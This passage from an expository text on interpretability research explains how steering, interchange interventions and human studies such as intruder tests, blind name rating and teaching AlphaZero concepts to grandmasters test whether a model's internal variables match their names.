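In a language model, the researcher can add a direction $d$ to the activity while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

Steering adds a direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activity. The direction may come from an SAE or a probe, or from subtracting the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The prompt and the random draws that select each word should be the same with and without the edit. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. A weak edit may have no visible effect, and a strong one can fill the text with the concept but ruin its quality, so researchers have to score both the concept and the quality of the text.

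AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared several sources of directions with prompting on two Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE directions were not competitive. For detecting concepts, simple directions such as the difference between two averages did best. Prompting doesn't reveal which internal variable carries a concept, so its success at steering isn't evidence for or against the name of an SAE variable.

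Steerling-8B comes with labelled directions. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) reports Guide Labs' test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, in which a Mistral language model scored the results. Steering clearly worked, raising the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, but it also lowered the text's quality score by 16 percent, from 1.633 to 1.371. The test didn't include any other method, so it can't show whether the labelled directions work better than a prompt.

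The test also doesn't show that the model relies on those concepts when nobody edits them. Steerling's output layer is linear, so adding the vector for "tenant-landlord legal relations" necessarily raises the scores of the words it promotes. The test checks that those words suit the concept's name and that the text stays readable.

Few researchers test names in this way. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists ten studies that measured how well an automatically written description predicts a variable's activity and only three that steered with the variable. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for causal tests.

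### Swapping a value between two inputs

Steering requires someone to choose a strength. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the new value from another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that the latent variable $z$ holds the sum of the first two. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3. The answer is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 4, 5, 6, and record $z$.
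3. Run the base input again, but replace $z$ with the recorded value.
4. Compare the answer with the prediction.

If $z$ holds the sum of the first two numbers, the new answer should be $9 + 3 = 12$. If it holds only the first number, the answer should be $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. Everything outside $z$ must keep its value from the base input, except later calculations that depend on $z$. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the prediction is right. Because the prediction is exact, this test is stricter than checking whether an edit changes the output in roughly the right direction.

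But an edit can also pass by copying more than the intended attribute. If a researcher replaces a language model's entire state for "Paris" with its state for "Tokyo", the model will place the city in Japan but also give its language as Japanese. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues, therefore scores both whether the edit changes the chosen attribute and whether it leaves the others alone. Copying the whole state succeeds only at the first and averages 0.5, the same as changing nothing, so only a score above 0.5 shows that the edit has separated the attributes.

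The causal editing scores for trained and partly random SAEs came from a test of this kind. Tiwari and colleagues cite two other studies on the limits of SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger reported in 2024 that SAEs did poorly at separating facts that can change independently, and Makelov and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE dictionaries could give weaker control than dictionaries built with labels.

### States the model never enters

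All of these edits can put a model in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. McGrath and colleagues warned that editing AlphaZero's network might push it "far off-distribution" and make its later computation incoherent.

Some combinations of values are impossible in the world as well. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which cannot move without exposing the king to check. On a real board, changing whether the opponent can capture the queen means changing other facts about the position too. A researcher can edit that variable alone inside the network, but the result doesn't correspond to any possible board.

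An edit can also be extreme when each value looks ordinary. Suppose that drivers' caution and courtesy each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8, and that a researcher sets caution to 2 and courtesy to −2. Neither value is rare on its own, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$, so a difference of 4 is more than six standard deviations from its mean. A traversal or a concept correction can easily create such a driver.

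Interchange interventions reduce the problem because the model itself produced the new value. They don't remove it, since that value may never occur with the rest of the base input. Choosing pairs of inputs that differ in little besides the concept would help.

Researchers can also check how much the edit disturbs the model. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, removing the shared variables shortened the activity vector by only 5.7 percent on average, next-token probabilities changed little, and the model always answered "true" or "false". The last check is weak because a disrupted model can also give one of two permitted answers. The random control, which removed the same number of variables, is also weak. It hardly changed the next-token probabilities, so it doesn't show what an equally large but meaningless disturbance would do.

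A more thorough solution is to routinely include edited states in training. A policy that receives a new $z$ in every episode is trained on the whole range of $z$. Steerling's developers add concept vectors only at masked positions, to match its training conditions. The risk is that a model trained with edits can learn to respond well to them for the wrong reason, as in the alignment leakage in CEMs.

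The table matches each test to the claim it can support.

| Test | What must stay fixed | What success supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a control task | The finished model | The activity carries information about the concept | Whether the model uses it |
| TCAV | The model and the concept images | A tiny step in this direction would usually raise the class score | How large the effect is, and whether the direction contains other concepts |
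| Removing a direction | The rest of the activity | The model uses something in this direction | Whether that something is the named concept |
| Correcting a concept | The image, the other concepts and the label predictor | The label predictor uses the value as its name suggests | Whether the concept's representation also carries the label |
| Latent traversal | The other latent variables and the noise | The decoder turns the variable into the named factor | Whether the encoder assigns the right values to real data |
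| Adding a direction | The prompt, the random draws and the size of the edit | The direction can produce the concept in the output | Whether the unedited model relies on it |
| Interchange with a check on other attributes | The rest of the base run | On the tested pairs, the model uses the variable as the named concept and the edit spares the other attributes | Whether this holds for other inputs and untested attributes |

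## Whether people read the same meaning

These tests compare a variable with a measurement and involve no readers, but readability depends on what people expect when they see the variable's name. A variable that passes every test can still mislead a passenger who expects a car with "caution: high" to slow down near a school. A variable can also predict data very well even though nobody can say what its strongest examples have in common.

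### Four ways to ask people

Researchers can test for a recognisable pattern without naming it. They show a person five recorded drives on which $z$ is high and one on which it is low, in random order, and ask which drive doesn't belong. Guessing is right one time in six. If people pick the low-$z$ drive much more often than that, the other five must have something visible in common, though it might be rain rather than caution.

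In an unaided naming test, people see the high-$z$ drives and write down a name for $z$. No suggested names can influence them, but someone then has to decide whether "careful", "slow" and "keeps his distance" count as the same answer.

Blind rating avoids that problem. People rate how well several names fit the same drives, without knowing who or what proposed each one. The names should include near misses such as "town driving", because otherwise a high rating for "caution" might only mean that the raters are generous.

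Finally, researchers can show people the variable's name and value and ask them to predict what the car will do. This test is closest to how a passenger would use the dashboard and most likely to reveal the mistake about the school.

Such tests are fairly rare for language models. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists seven studies that used human judgement to evaluate descriptions of a model's internal variables. They suggest this is because labelling a variable that responds to several things is costly and often ambiguous, and because researchers in this field have mostly written explanations for other experts.

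### Better fit, less coherent topics

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, which learn from unlabelled documents. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics:

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\, \beta_k(w).$$

Here $\beta_k(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, and $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in document $d$. Training adjusts both to make the documents probable. People then name a topic from its most probable words. For example, one topic learned from newspaper articles had "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" among its top words.

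Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people could see a theme in a topic's words. They took the topic's five most probable words and added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it wouldn't stand out just by being rare. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" at once. Eight paid online workers looked for the intruder in each set of words. A topic's model precision is the share of workers who picked it.

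The researchers compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes that the topics' shares of a document are nearly independent, the correlated topic model (CTM) allows them to be correlated, and an older method, pLSI, makes no assumption about them. The researchers measured statistical fit by how well each model predicted the words in documents it wasn't trained on.

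The CTM generally predicted best, but its topics scored worst in the tests with people, while LDA's usually scored best. Adding topics also tended to improve prediction but lower model precision. Chang and colleagues conclude that better fit in these models often comes with less readable topics.

The CTM's lead in prediction was modest. It gave unseen documents a higher likelihood than the other models did in three of the six comparisons, although it ranked the words that actually occurred higher than they did in five. Part of its poor result with people may also come from the test, as Chang and colleagues point out. If a model has closely related topics for film and theatre, the intruder in the film topic may be a theatre word, which is hard to spot even if both topics make sense. The trend with the number of topics is based on only three topic counts per model and collection. The results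 show that researchers can't use fit as a measure of readability, but they don't show that better fit always makes topics harder to read.

A low score doesn't always mean a topic is meaningless. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had assigned it to the topic. They evidently recognised a political theme and thought "taxis" didn't fit it.

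A topic can also make sense as a list of words but turn up in the wrong documents. In a second task, workers saw an article's title and opening sentences with four topics, three of which the model had assigned to the article. They had to find the fourth. The score for a document is

$$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \big(\log \theta_{\text{intruder}} - \log \theta_{\text{chosen by } s}\big),$$

where $S$ is the number of workers. If the true intruder has a share of 0.01 and a worker picks a topic with a share of 0.20, that worker contributes $\log(0.01/0.20) \approx -3$. The score is 0 when everyone finds the intruder. People and models agreed well on the article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and poorly on the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. The CTM generally did worst on this task too.

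An automatic score would be cheaper than paying eight workers, but the one that Chang and colleagues tried was a poor substitute. It measured how similar the displayed words were according to WordNet, a database of word meanings, and its correlation with model precision was only 0.11. A topic could therefore score as coherent and still puzzle readers. The number of dictionary senses per word was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of −0.24.

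### Names written by people and by a machine

Guide Labs trained the language model Steerling-8B with labelled concepts. The company had to find out whether people would recognise concepts that a clustering program had formed and a language model had named, and it describes its study in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Nine people first tried to name concepts unaided. For each concept, they saw only the words that occur unusually often in its texts, wrote a name, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The study collected 303 responses on 100 concepts from all major subject areas, usually three per concept. The rating was 4 or 5 in 55 percent of responses, 3 in 27 percent, and 1 or 2 in 17 percent, meaning that the words seemed incoherent or noisy. Raters were unanimous about whether the words were coherent for only 53 percent of the concepts.

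Eight people then rated rival names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written. The near misses were the names of other concepts, chosen because the name was similar or the concept was a neighbour in a library classification.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Written by a person | 3.50 | 402 |
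| Near miss with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Near miss from the classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic | 1.62 | 8 |

In direct comparisons, the language model's name beat a person's name with a probability of 0.62 (95 percent interval 0.58 to 0.66). The design should have favoured the people, because they wrote their names from the same word lists that the raters used, whereas the model had seen 50 to 100 of the short tags from which the concept was formed. If the model's names read more smoothly, that could explain part of their half-point lead over people's names. Smooth wording alone can't explain their success, because the near misses came from the same naming process and scored much lower.

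The lead was also smaller for concepts whose words had seemed incoherent in the first phase, at 0.22 points compared with more than 0.5 for the others. This fits the developers' view that the language model was naming a real pattern rather than inventing a plausible name, which it could have done for any list.

In the second phase, all eight raters rated the same 20 concepts. These make up 160 of the 205 sets of ratings, so the averages depend mainly on 20 of the 33,732 concepts. The developers calculate that this is enough to compare the two kinds of name on average, but acknowledge that it doesn't validate each concept. Some of the concepts also need expert knowledge that not every rater had.

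The word lists came from texts that the labelling program had assigned to each concept, not from Steerling's internal activity. The study is therefore evidence that people understand most of the names, but it can't show that Steerling's "criminal trials" variable behaves as they would expect.

### Image concepts without labels

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked people about variables that a model had learned without concept labels. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) classifies images using a small set of concepts, each present or absent. Training rewards the model for reconstructing each image and predicting its class, and encourages each concept to be present in only a limited share of images. Each concept also has a vector that can hold details, such as a vehicle's colour.

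In the user study, 72 participants answered 18 questions each. Half of the questions were about LCBM and half about BotCL, an earlier model that also learns its concepts without labels. Participants looked for an intruder among five images, chose the image that completed a set, or described a set in one or two words. An answer of "none" to either of the first two kinds of question counted as an error.

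De Santis and colleagues report that accuracy with LCBM was up to 25 percent higher than with BotCL for finding the intruder and up to 64 percent higher for completing the set. These are maximums, so the typical gain was probably smaller. BotCL was a fairly weak baseline. SENN, another model trained without concept labels, had matched human labels better than either version of BotCL on all five data sets with labelled concepts, but the user study didn't include it.

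For the naming task, the researchers used a language model to measure how similar people's descriptions were. Similarity was up to 0.35 higher for LCBM. This score measures whether people agree with each other, not whether they are right. Participants who saw no common theme had to write "no pattern", so if the calculation included those answers, a concept that nobody could name would get a perfect score.

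The image sets came from each concept's strongest examples, which can misrepresent the rest. One concept learned from small photographs appeared to represent trucks, but it was also active on a photograph of a turtle. It counted against the class "turtle" there, so it did little harm, but a person who relied on the name would have looked for a truck. LCBM also recalculates each concept's weight for every image, so a person who knows a concept's name still doesn't know how much it will affect the next prediction. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the model's answers.

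### Teaching a concept that has no name

A person might also learn what a variable means without having a word for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested this with four chess grandmasters and concepts found in the chess program AlphaZero. The researchers searched AlphaZero's activity for directions linked to its plans. They kept the directions that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn to use, then selected chess positions that strongly represented each one.

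One of the players had a rating between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, but no name or explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was a test of predicting the model's behaviour. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

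| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The researchers consider this evidence that the players had learned the concepts. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. One player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, he had developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and the player called this "clever" when he saw it.

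The players may have learned more than their scores show, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

But all four players received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The final puzzles also differed from the first ones, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty could vary. If the final puzzles were easier, scores would have risen without any learning. The players could also have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of a particular concept. Also testing each player on puzzles for concepts they had not studied would have helped distinguish these explanations.

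Even so, the study is encouraging for discovered variables that have no obvious label. The researchers needed several phrases to describe the bishop concept and made sense of it through its links to known concepts such as "space" and "recapture", while the players had only examples. But the players were among the best in the world at finding patterns in such examples, so passengers in a car might need much more help.

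### Language models in place of raters

A few people can't check descriptions of tens of thousands of latent variables, so researchers often use a language model instead. In a method Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 reads a description of a neuron and predicts its activity on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

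Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description. A language model may also draw on knowledge that the intended reader lacks. It could use the name "Sicilian Defence pawn structures" to predict accurately, while a person who doesn't play chess would learn nothing from it. Partly random sparse autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones on a test of this kind, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of human understanding.

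A language model can replace human raters only if it agrees with them on individual cases. People's relevance ratings were somewhat higher on average than those of Guide Labs' judge, Mistral, but averages are weak evidence of agreement. A judge that rates three names 1, 3 and 5 has the same average as a person who rates them 5, 3 and 1.

Human disagreement also limits how closely any judge can match people's ratings. In the unaided naming phase, the intraclass correlation was 0.43, so 43 percent of the variance in ratings came from differences between concepts, and the rest came from differences between raters and from chance. Even a judge that gave every concept its true average rating would have an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$ with one person's ratings. With the average of three people's ratings, the limit rises to about 0.83.

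The developers argue that their study of names supports using a language model as a judge, but the study tested how well a language model writes names, and people judged them. The judging tasks also differ. The automatic judge compares a name with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes, whereas people compared it with words from labelled texts.

The developers could test the judge directly by giving Mistral the same 170 combinations of concept and name that people rated. Its ratings of names that are close but wrong would matter most, since a judge that rejects only obviously bad names could still have a high overall correlation with people's ratings. Using a different judge would also help, since Mistral generated the names.

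In the chess study, every concept had passed a test of whether another AI system could learn it, but passing did not guarantee that a person would learn it too. One small example is a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept before the training, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The researchers caution that teaching people may be inherently different from teaching AI systems.
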